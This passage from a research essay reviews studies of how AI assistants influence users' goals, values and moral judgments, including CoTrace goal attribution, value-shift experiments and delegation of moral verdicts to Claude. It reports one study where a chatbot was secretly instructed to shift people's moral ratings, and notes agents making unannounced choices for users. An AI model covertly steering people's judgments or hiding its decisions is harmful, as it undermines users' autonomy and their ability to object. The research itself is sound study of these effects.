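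$$g = (o, R), \quad R = \{r_1, \dots, r_k\}$$

For a holiday, the outcome $o$ might be a week by the sea in Portugal. Each requirement $r$ is a condition that a plan either meets or fails, such as costing less than €900. CoTrace works in four steps:

1. A language model splits every message into small actions, such as requesting or suggesting something. It marks each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
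2. The model lists the requirements, notes which action created each one, and records any later changes or deletions.
3. For each requirement, the software picks out earlier messages with similar content. The model then judges whether each action in them influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. The software adds up the scores. An indirect influence scores 1 to 3 and a direct one 4 or 5, with 5 for the message that introduced the requirement.

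The total for one party $p$ in one role $\rho$ is

$$\text{total} = \sum_{a \,\in\, A_{p,\rho}} I(a, r)$$

Here $A_{p,\rho}$ stands for the actions the party took in that role, and $I(a, r)$ is the score for the influence of action $a$ on requirement $r$.

Suppose the woman asks for her week by the sea and sets a limit of €900. The assistant sends a plan and suggests a cooking class on Tuesday. She replies that she would like a course of at least three days. The assistant finds one and adds that the flat should be within walking distance of the school. The scores for shaping the goal might look like this:

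| Requirement | Woman | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Costs less than €900 | 5, for stating it | 0 |
| Includes a cooking course of at least three days | 5, for stating it | 3, for suggesting a class |
| Flat within walking distance of the school | 2, for asking for the longer course | 5, for stating it |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

By this count, the assistant did 40% of the goal-shaping, although it stated only a third of the requirements. The result depends on fine distinctions. If the model had treated the class as part of writing the plan, the class's three points would have counted as carrying out the goal, and the assistant's share would have been 5 points out of 17, or 29%.

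### Who fills in the details?

The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, with assistants that included older versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Users did most of the work of shaping the goals. The models did 11–26% of it, depending on the task, and nearly all the work of carrying the goals out.

The models rarely set the overall aim. They contributed more to the smaller tasks within it, and most to individual requirements. In data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Their requirements tended to be technical details and checks, which users seldom mentioned. In writing and planning they contributed less, and mostly added things users might have asked for themselves.

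Assistants also influenced requirements that users stated, mostly when users reacted to a draft or other material from the assistant. The researchers based this finding on only 30 requirements, which they sorted by hand, but it fits Slovic's account of constructed preferences.

However, CoTrace can't show what people would have asked for without the assistant. A traveller who sees a 6 a.m. flight in a draft and asks for a later one may have always hated early mornings but not thought to say so. In that case, the draft prompted the requirement without changing what she wanted.

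Language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also did the labelling. One researcher checked samples of the labels and agreed with 92–97% of them, depending on the type. Most of the mistakes about influence credited the wrong party. In some, an assistant had turned a user's broad aim into specific requirements, but the labelling model gave the user most of the credit. The researchers also corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random, and the main patterns mostly remained. This is reassuring about random mistakes but less so about consistent ones, such as crediting users too often.

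### Chatbots, agents and vague users

In a second set of real conversations, people worked with agents that could use tools on their own. These agents introduced far fewer requirements than the chatbots did, even though we might expect an agent that acts more independently to shape its user's goals more.

| Task | Share of requirements from chatbots | Share from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | 5% |
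| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The two sets of conversations involved different people and requests, so the researchers also ran simulations in which a language model played the user. Requiring the assistant to send a message before using its tools, instead of letting it use them silently, raised its share of the requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%.

The quieter agents may have made just as many decisions, because CoTrace counts only goals and requirements that someone states. If an agent discards every flight with a stop in Madrid and never mentions it, its score doesn't change. An agent that explains its plans will look more influential by this measure, but its user has a better chance to object.

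In the simulations, the assistants' share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when users gave only loose hints about what they wanted, and to 51% when users asked open questions and invited suggestions. The extra requirements had no clear benefit, since their number was almost unrelated to the quality of the finished work. Real people may be less compliant than simulated ones, but those who say little about what they want will plausibly leave more of it to the assistant.

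In a small study of whether people recognise these contributions, ten participants each planned one trip with a chatbot and another with a human partner. They rated who had contributed what to the chatbot session, looked at CoTrace's analysis of it, and rated it again. The largest change was 1.8 points on a five-point scale, and it concerned the work rather than the goal. Participants decided they had done less of the work than they first thought.

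Their views about who had shaped the goal moved in both directions. Ratings of their own part changed by one point on average, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, leaving a net rise of 0.2. Ratings of the assistant's part changed by 1.6 points on average, with a slight net fall. The analysis made people reconsider, but it didn't generally persuade them that the assistant had shaped their goals more than they had realised.

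Nine of the ten did notice something new about the session. One said that although they agreed with the result, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another objected that the analysis ignored the mental work of choosing among the assistant's suggestions. This is reasonable, because a person who weighs five ideas and picks one has done more than the record of their reply suggests. The scores on the screen may also have swayed people's second ratings, and no comparison group saw a misleading analysis.

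### Values during a conversation

An assistant can fill in a person's goal without affecting the values behind it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a conversation with an assistant changes how people rank their values, even when the assistant is told not to steer them.

They used a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which people rate how well short descriptions fit them, from 1 to 6. The answers give scores for four groups of values. The two with a personal focus are openness to change ($O$) and self-enhancement ($E$), which includes achievement and power. The two with a social focus are conservation ($C$), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence ($T$), or concern for others and the wider world.

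Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from her scores. They then calculated how far she favoured personal over social values:

$$F = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}$$

The numbers reflect how many descriptions belong to each group. When $F$ is above zero, the person puts more weight on the personal side.

The 200 participants, all American adults, went through three rounds. In each round, they read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote advice for that person and filled in part of the questionnaire. One poster had to choose between taking a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. The other two dilemmas also involved a conflict between personal ambitions and obligations to other people.

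Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and make no recommendations, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

Immediately afterwards, people who had talked with a model had shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than the readers had. The shift was smallest for Gemini and largest for ChatGPT, but the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. The shift came mainly from higher self-enhancement scores, and people's raw ratings of concern for others changed little.

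In the third round, which used a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group had almost disappeared, ranging from −0.06 to 0.08 points. The gap narrowed because the groups that had used a chatbot moved part of the way back, by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the control group drifted about 0.11 points further towards personal values.

It isn't clear what caused the temporary shift. Rahman and colleagues think the models' biases are the most plausible explanation, because commercial models favoured the values of Western, individualistic societies in earlier tests. But the conversations also took about 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text, and they could raise considerations the text left out. People who spend longer thinking about a stranger's career may have ambition more in mind, whoever they discuss it with. A fairer comparison would give people the same amount of time to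 think alone or talk with another person.

The gap closed quickly, which suggests that the conversation changed which values people were thinking about most, rather than their lasting values. This resembles biased scanning, one possible explanation for the effect of autocomplete. A brief change can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision during it, such as accepting a job.

People can also change a choice without changing their values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but two framed them with appeals to particular values, one to favour lower spending and the other to favour higher. Participants' preferences diverged in the directions the two chatbots favoured. However, about a third of conservatives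 moved against the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals moved against the one that favoured increases. Participants may have kept their existing values but connected the budget to different ones among them.

### Do the changes last?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a much more lasting effect. The researchers asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who did her job badly. After rating each of four acts, participants discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

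| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgment stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the judgment more lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None, unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Despite its title, the study measured attitudes to particular acts, not values. Someone may become more tolerant of one manager's favouritism and still care about fairness as much as before. Ratings of how much punishment the person being judged deserved also showed no consistent lasting change, so changes in moral judgment didn't reliably carry over to views on punishment.

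The design makes it hard to know how long the effect lasted. An unusually high or low rating is partly due to chance, so people tend to give a more moderate one the next time. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where they would tend to drift anyway. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at acts from the unrelated chats whose ratings had started on the same side of the scale. Those ratings stayed the same in the first five minutes, so chance doesn't explain the immediate change.

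Over the next two weeks, though, the comparison ratings that had started above 5 also fell, while those the chatbot had lowered hardly moved. The researchers take this as evidence that the chatbot's effect persisted. The gap between the two sets also narrowed, so some of the two-week change would have happened without any persuasion. The chatbot may well have a lasting effect, but it is probably smaller than the table suggests.

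Discussing the case might also account for part of the immediate effect. Spending five minutes on both sides of a question could moderate an extreme opinion even if nobody was trying to change it, and the people who talked about cats and dogs had no such discussion. A better test would include a chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side, and another that tried to make the ratings more extreme.

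These results are compatible with those of Rahman and colleagues. In the Hong Kong study, the chatbot argued for a particular answer and people later rated the same acts again, so they could have remembered its arguments or their earlier ratings. Rahman and colleagues asked about broad values after people had moved on to a different dilemma. An opinion about one case could easily outlast a passing change in which values seem important.

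### Asking an assistant for moral verdicts

Few people use a chatbot secretly instructed to change their morals, but some ask an ordinary assistant what is right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

They were interested in what they call disempowerment, which includes making value judgments that don't reflect one's own values. They couldn't observe users' real values in a conversation, so they measured how far users handed their value judgments to Claude. Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the research:

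| Level | What the user does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for Claude's opinion about values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on Claude for value judgments, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Leaves moral judgment to Claude systematically | 1 in 2,100 |

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the levels. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale that includes "none", so the rates are rough. They also cover conversations about every topic, and around 40% of those were about software development. The researchers found the most potential for disempowerment of any kind in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% reached at least the moderate level.

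Sharma and colleagues examined 7,883 conversations with Claude in which users handed over value judgments to a moderate or severe degree. Claude often judged the character of someone in the user's life, for example by calling a partner "toxic", or told the user what to do. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. They treated the assistant as an adviser, so it had not faded from their attention, but they may have thought less about how it reached its verdicts from only one side of the story.

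People can ask an assistant for a verdict without changing their values. A woman who asks whether it is selfish to travel without her sister, for example, may want reassurance about a decision she has already made. In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that conflicted with their own values. But they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted the judgment a month later or never noticed the conflict.

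The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgment that went against her own values. Part of that difference comes from the method, since the signs often included expressions of regret. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

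The favourable ratings are still a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that an assistant has respected its user's values. Someone who wants a firm answer about her partner may be pleased to get one, whether or not it reflects what she cares about. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model by using it to choose among 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Unlike users' ratings, which seemed to favour such answers, the model's choices neither increased nor reduced their rate by much.

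### Filling in, reordering and replacing a goal

The evidence is strongest for the claim that assistants help fill in users' goals. Some requirements come directly from the assistant, and users state others after reading its drafts. We don't know how many of these requirements users would have reached without the assistant, or how many they would later regret. Good travel agents add details too, so a high CoTrace score is not a sign that something has gone wrong.

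There is some evidence that a conversation can change priorities. Rahman and colleagues assigned people to the models at random, which makes their result more persuasive than any pattern in conversation logs. But they measured people's general values while those people advised strangers. They did not ask anyone to rank the requirements of their own goals, so we can't conclude that an assistant would lead a traveller to put comfort ahead of cost. She would be spending her own money, which might make her harder to sway. She might also talk to the assistant for longer and tell it more about herself.

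Except for systems that openly write goals for people, none of these studies shows an assistant replacing one goal with another. This could be hard to spot even in a complete record, because a goal can change through a series of small additions. The woman who wanted a quiet week by the sea ends up telling her friend that she is going to Portugal to learn to cook. CoTrace would have counted each new requirement as a contribution to her goal, but its scores don't show whether the additions serve the quiet week or have replaced it.

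A better test would make people choose between the old goal and the additions. Before planning, travellers could say which requirements they would be most reluctant to give up. Some would then plan with an assistant and others without one. Afterwards, the researchers could offer the woman either a quiet week on the beach with no classes or a cooking course in a noisy town inland. If people who had used an assistant gave up their original priorities more often than the others did, the assistant would have done more than fill in the details. The difference Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared by the next task, so the researchers should offer the choice again a few weeks later, before anyone has paid a deposit.

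## Does it matter whether users notice the influence?

An assistant could change what people want while they are fully aware of it, as friends do whenever they recommend something. Anyone who thinks fading matters therefore has to predict more than that assistants influence their users. Three predictions follow from the idea:

1. Users mostly don't notice the influence.
2. The same suggestions have more influence when the assistant takes up less of the user's attention.
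3. The influence weakens when something makes it visible.

Unnoticed influence is the easiest of these to look for, but finding it would be only weak evidence that an assistant has faded into use, because people also overlook influences that have nothing to do with tools.

### How well do people know what influenced them?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

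Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices much as an onlooker would, by working out what could plausibly have caused them. Such explanations are correct when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment also found that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements.

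If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the woman planning her week in Portugal should easily trace the cooking class to the assistant, because the suggestion is on the screen. She is less likely to mention where the class appeared in the plan or what the assistant left out.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of the 1977 paper "mixed" because psychologists cited it constantly but no experimental programme had continued the research. They offered their own method, choice blindness, as a way to do so.

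The method comes from an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. People looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

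*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people spotted only 13% of the switches at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect, and that people weren't just afraid to say that something odd was going on. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* recounts later experiments that found choice blindness in consumer and moral decisions too.

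*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how blind these people really are. The researchers ran two computer experiments with 64 people in all and switched the picture in 8 of 30 trials. People reported 56% of the switches when the pictures were colour photographs and 60% when they were faces. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs. From these answers, the researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the switches they hadn't reported.

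That average combines 83% for photographs with only 29% for faces, which are closer to the original experiment. These are the shares of initially unreported switches that people later identified. Faces are hard to remember, so the lower figure may leave out some switches that people noticed and then forgot. Participants' pupils also widened after a switch whether or not they reported it, which suggests surprise, although other researchers have interpreted the same response as mental effort without awareness. A switch made with a card trick is also more convincing than one made by a computer, because people readily suspect computers of making mistakes.

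Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never reported a switch, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. A traveller using an assistant might likewise notice a class she hadn't asked for and say nothing because she assumes this is how travel planners work, so her silence wouldn't show that she had missed it.

Choice blindness differs from most influence by assistants, because it involves giving people an option they have just turned down. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested more directly whether people can tell how much an algorithm has influenced them. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, first alone and then with three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too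 high, and one made large random errors.

People always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it, but their estimates still drifted about two points to the right while they worked with the biased algorithm. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally by Glickman and Sharot's measures. They also rated the biased algorithm's influence about the same as that of the random one, which hadn't biased them.

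It is debatable whether gains in accuracy and bias can be measured on one scale. But the result supports the prediction that people underestimate some influences, and it fits the finding by Jakesch and colleagues that few writers thought a biased autocomplete had affected their argument. It doesn't support fading as the explanation, because people were paying attention to the algorithm when they misjudged its influence. Its answer appeared on the screen in every trial, and they had to decide each time how much weight to give it.

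### Goals that people know a model wrote

An assistant that writes people's goals for them should have a great deal of influence if people adopt whatever it proposes. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 470 American adults who hadn't made any New Year's resolutions for 2026.

Participants first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two groups. People in one group read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own. Those in the other group each received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written based on what they wrote about their year. They knew where the goals came from and had to retype them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

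| Measure | Goals people wrote | Goals the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Quality by the SMART criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

Another language model scored the quality of the goals, and human raters who checked 90 of them found a similar advantage for the model. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something, here a goal, is "mine". To compare the sizes of differences like these, researchers divide the gap between the two averages by the typical spread of people's answers. For ownership, this gives

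$$d = \frac{6.22 - 4.19}{\sqrt{(0.86^2 + 1.90^2)/2}} \approx 1.38$$

By convention, an effect above 0.8 is large. The 1.90 in the formula is the spread in the group with the model's goals, more than twice the spread in the other group. People in that group disagreed much more about whether the goals were their own, and some evidently felt that they were.

The model's better-written goals made people less confident of achieving them, although Chi and colleagues had expected people to be at least as confident. When 332 of the participants returned two weeks later, those who had written their own goals remembered them more accurately, even though the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. Their sense of ownership was also still much higher, at 5.84 against 4.23.

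People reported their own actions, and those who felt guilty about ignoring their own goals may have exaggerated. People who wrote their own goals could also choose something they already planned to do. The model had only a short reflection on the past year to work from, so it may have picked goals that mattered less to them. Chi and colleagues estimate that ownership accounts for 32% of the difference in action, but the uncertainty ranges from almost nothing to about twice that. A goal that suited someone badly would reduce both her sense of ownership and her willingness to act, which would make ownership look like the cause.

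Even with these doubts, the experiment is strong evidence against the claim that users take up whatever an assistant proposes. The goals were clear, well structured and based on what people had just written about their lives, and many people still held back. The model may have had some influence, since nearly half of those who received its goals acted on two or more. But the experiment had no group without goals, so we can't tell how many people would have done the same things anyway.

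The results are compatible with the narrower claim that assistants influence users' goals mainly when users don't notice the influence. The woman going to Portugal saw one cooking class in a draft and asked in her own words for a longer course, so the course may well feel like her idea. She might have objected if the assistant had announced, "Your goal is to learn to cook."

However, nobody in the experiment received the model's goals without knowing it, so the results don't confirm the narrower claim. People who wrote their own goals also put in more thought, and that effort may have made them value the goals more. Chi and colleagues mention the "IKEA effect", in which people value furniture more after assembling it themselves. To separate effort from awareness, researchers could give everyone finished goals based on the same reflection, then tell some people that a model chose the goals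 and others that it only tidied up aims they had already expressed. If the second group felt more ownership of the goals and did more to pursue them, awareness would be part of the explanation.

### Better goals without more commitment

An assistant can also help with goals that users choose themselves. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked 543 people in the UK to set a personal goal and plan how to pursue it, using one of five chatbots. The simplest worked like a form, with two fixed messages about good goals and plans. Another led people through the process in scripted steps. The other three kept these steps and added examples, feedback, or both from GPT-4o.

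The feedback made the largest difference, and offering examples without it brought no improvement over the scripted steps. If someone planned to act "this evening", the chatbot might ask for a more definite time. On a scale from 0 to 4, the specificity of people's goals averaged 2.15 with the simplest chatbot and 3.62 with the one that combined all the features. The quality of their plans rose from 0.85 to 3.24, also out of 4.

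Commitment didn't rise with quality. It was 4.22 out of 5 with the simplest chatbot and 3.96 with the full one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis. People's intention to carry out their plan was clearly lower with the full chatbot, at 5.22 out of 7 compared with 5.87.

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that the questions made people realise how much effort their goals would take, or left them feeling less in control. The lower rating could also reflect a more demanding plan rather than weaker motivation. People rated their intention to do whatever they had planned, and someone may be less sure of running at seven on Tuesday morning than of "exercising more". The study ended once people had set their goals, so it didn't measure which group did more to achieve them.

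People in this experiment named their own goals and their motivation still didn't improve, which makes it less likely that authorship explains everything Chi and colleagues found. In a later study of career goals by Schimpf's group, which Chi and colleagues also describe, people with an AI coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who answered similar questions in writing. The benefit may therefore have come from thinking the goal through, which people can do without an assistant.

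### Does a label weaken the influence?

Telling people that an AI is involved is the simplest way to make its influence visible. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot found that this can strengthen the influence, whereas the fading thesis predicts that it would weaken it.

They began by showing 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asking whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it exaggerated the slight bias, classifying 65% of the groups as more sad. A new set of people then judged groups of faces, saw the network's classification of each one and could change their own answers.

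Over 300 trials, these people adopted the bias. They gave "more sad" as their own first answer about half the time before seeing the network's answers, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase. This is the feedback loop in the paper's title, in which a machine learns a small bias from people, amplifies it, and makes them more biased.

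The researchers mislabelled the source of some answers to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their source. The table gives the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer.

| Where the answers came from | Labelled as AI | Labelled as another person |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Other people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Whether the network's answers were labelled as AI or human mattered more than their real source. People deferred to the answers about twice as often when they thought they came from an AI as when they thought the same answers came from a person. The label also affected how much bias people picked up over time, although less clearly. When the network's answers were labelled as human, the share of people's own answers that were "more sad" reached only 55% in the last block.

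Glickman and Sharot suggest that people thought an AI would be better at the task, in which case it was reasonable to follow it. The result shows that telling people about an AI can increase its influence if they take the label as a sign of competence. It doesn't test fading, because the other party's answer was equally visible under both labels.

That may be why labelled answers and openly written goals had such different effects. People can believe that a machine is better than they are at judging a crowd of faces in half a second, but they have less reason to think it can better judge what they want from the coming year. The label "AI" may reassure a user when a travel planner gives the time of the last bus, but remind her to decide for herself when it predicts that she would love a cooking class.

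Influence can also continue after people stop seeing its source. In another experiment with 100 people, one group saw images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. The group knew that an AI had made the images. They picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% of the time afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase.

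### Knowing about the AI without crediting it

People may also know what an AI contributed and choose not to mention it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and post them on a website. The participants wrote one themselves. For the other three, GPT-3 supplied a text they could edit slightly, three texts to choose from, or a single text they had to accept.

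For all three kinds of AI postcard, people tended to say that the text should belong to the AI and not to them. But when they filled in the author's name on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each kind. Some saw the AI as just a tool, and one worried that friends would be offended to learn that the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write.

In a second study, 96 people received a finished postcard and picked its author from a list that included the AI. This time, 74% credited the AI. They also received a postcard supposedly written by a person called Sasha, and 82% credited Sasha or another human writer. People credited the AI much more often than in the first study, which suggests that many in the first study left it out because the form didn't prompt them.

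A traveller who tells her friends about "my plan" without mentioning the assistant may still know which parts it wrote. To find out whether she noticed its influence, researchers have to ask her directly where each part came from and include the assistant among the possible answers.

### What visibility costs

Making an AI's influence visible can have different effects. General warnings about bias didn't protect autocomplete users from its influence, and a label made an AI's answers more persuasive. But people who knew that a model had written their goals were much less inclined to adopt them. In the small CoTrace study, an analysis of the session shifted users' views of the assistant's role in both directions.

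People probably need to see different things for different kinds of influence. The woman could better judge the cooking class if she knew that she hadn't asked for one, and what else she could do on a Tuesday. A note next to the class could include both, and she would see it while she still had a decision to make. An "AI-generated" label at the top of the plan wouldn't include either. The note would be close to Wheeler's proposal for tools that attract some attention without forcing the user to stop.

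Such notes would make the assistant slower to use. A plan for a week might contain forty small decisions, and reviewing them all would take a user about as much work as planning the trip herself. She would probably also stop reading the notes after the first few. An assistant could flag only additions that change the goal, such as a class that takes up three days, and not the choice between two similar cafés. It would then have to judge which additions mattered to her, and she might not notice its mistakes.

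Noticing the influence can also make people give up good suggestions. In the experiment with moving dots, people who worked with the accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They would have lost this improvement if a warning had made them distrust every algorithm. Someone who wants to get fitter may drop a sensible exercise goal because it doesn't feel like hers. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, the loss of ownership was greatest among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help.

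Chi and colleagues recommend that users write the first draft of a goal and let the assistant suggest improvements. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, and small contributions from the user may not be enough. People who retyped the model's goals had a weak sense of ownership. In a study by Draxler and colleagues, people who could change up to 30 words of a postcard felt more in control than people who had to accept the text as it was, but they didn't feel significantly more ownership.

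Chi and colleagues also want designers to measure ownership by asking users "Does this feel like your goal?" The answers could help identify goals that users are unlikely to pursue, but they are a poor test of whether an assistant has influenced the user. An assistant could suggest a cooking class, then get a user to explain in her own words why she would enjoy it. This could make her feel strongly that the idea was her own, even though the assistant introduced it.

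People seem to rely on their own actions to judge what they have chosen. In an experiment reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through the wrong action, and their later preferences changed. An interface that has users carry out more of the steps themselves might therefore make its influence harder to recognise.

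### How to test fading itself

None of these experiments varied how noticeable an assistant was while keeping its suggestions the same. Glickman and Sharot changed the label on an answer that was always in view. Chi and colleagues changed who wrote the goals, which also changed the goals' content and how much effort people put in. Dotov and colleagues made a tool more noticeable by disturbing it, but the tool was a computer mouse, which doesn't make suggestions.

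An experiment could combine the disturbed mouse with a biased travel planner. All participants would say what they wanted from a holiday, then plan it with an assistant that offered a fixed set of suggestions.

1. **Vary the direction.** For half of the people, the suggestions would favour a cooking course, and for the other half, a quiet week on the beach.
2. **Vary the fading.** Half of each group would use a smooth interface. For the others, the panel with the suggestions would sometimes flicker or respond late, but it would show the same words for the same length of time.
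3. **Check the manipulation.** A background task, such as counting tones, would measure how much attention the interface took up. A memory test at the end would check that both groups had read the suggestions.
4. **Measure the goal.** A few days later and away from the assistant, everyone would choose between the course and the quiet week, with a real chance of winning the holiday they picked.
5. **Ask about influence last.** Only after the choice would the researchers ask people whether the assistant had affected it.

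If $Y$ is the share of people who choose the course, the effect of fading is the difference between two differences:

$$\Delta = \left(Y_{\text{smooth, course}} - Y_{\text{smooth, beach}}\right) - \left(Y_{\text{disturbed, course}} - Y_{\text{disturbed, beach}}\right)$$

Suppose that with the smooth interface, 60% choose the course after suggestions that favour it and 40% after suggestions that favour the beach. With the disturbed interface, the figures are 55% and 45%. The assistant then shifts choices by 20 points when it fades and by 10 when it doesn't, so $\Delta$ is 10 points. With $n$ people in each of the four groups, the standard error of $\Delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Researchers would need about 780 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual significance threshold. The total, more than 3,000 people, is somewhat larger than the combined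 sample of the two autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

A flickering panel might also make people trust the assistant less, which could reduce its influence for a reason unrelated to attention. A second version of the experiment could avoid this by keeping the interface unchanged and giving half the participants a week's practice with it, since people notice a tool less as they become skilled with it. Practice may also increase trust, so the researchers should measure trust in both versions. They could also test the remedy by adding a group that sees a note beside each suggestion they hadn't asked for.

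If the suggestions shifted people's choices equally in all the groups, fading would not be needed to explain the assistant's influence. The way people construct preferences from whatever is in front of them might be enough to explain it. The shift could even be larger with the disturbed interface, because an assistant that interrupts more may also give people more suggestions to consider.

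## When is a preference formed with an assistant still the user's own?

The woman planning her week in Portugal wants a cooking course, and an assistant gave her the idea. That alone can't make the wish less hers. She wants to be by the sea because her parents took her there every summer, and she didn't choose that either. Every preference has causes outside the person who holds it, so if those disqualified a preference, nobody would have any of their own.

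Philosophers usually treat this as a question about autonomy, which means governing oneself by motives that are in some sense one's own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), John Christman argues that any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, because we hold them responsible for what they do and let them run their own lives. He adds that people can lack autonomy in one matter and have it in others, so a smoker who can't control her smoking may still be autonomous in other matters. We can therefore ask whether the woman's wish for a cooking course is her own without deciding whether she is autonomous overall.

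### Three tests of ownership

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) argues that a desire is a person's own when she wants it to be the one she acts on, regardless of where it came from. People have first-order desires to do things and second-order desires about which of these should move them. If two addicts crave a drug equally strongly, but one hates the craving and the other is content with it, only the second has made the craving his own.

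If the woman is glad to be someone who learns things on holiday and wants this to guide her trip, her wish for the course is her own, whoever suggested it. But she may have asked for a quiet week because she always crams too much into her holidays and wants to stop. In that case she might feel drawn to the course, wish she weren't, and book it anyway. Frankfurt would say she acted on a desire she didn't identify with.

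Christman points out that "identify" is ambiguous. If it only means acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, the unhappy addict can do that too. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because people dislike plenty of traits that are clearly their own. The woman may also have no view about what kind of holidaymaker to be. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, makes a similar point about choosing chocolate ice cream over vanilla. The choice goes against none of the chooser's values, but only because her values have nothing to do with it. Many of the small things an assistant adds to a plan are probably like this.

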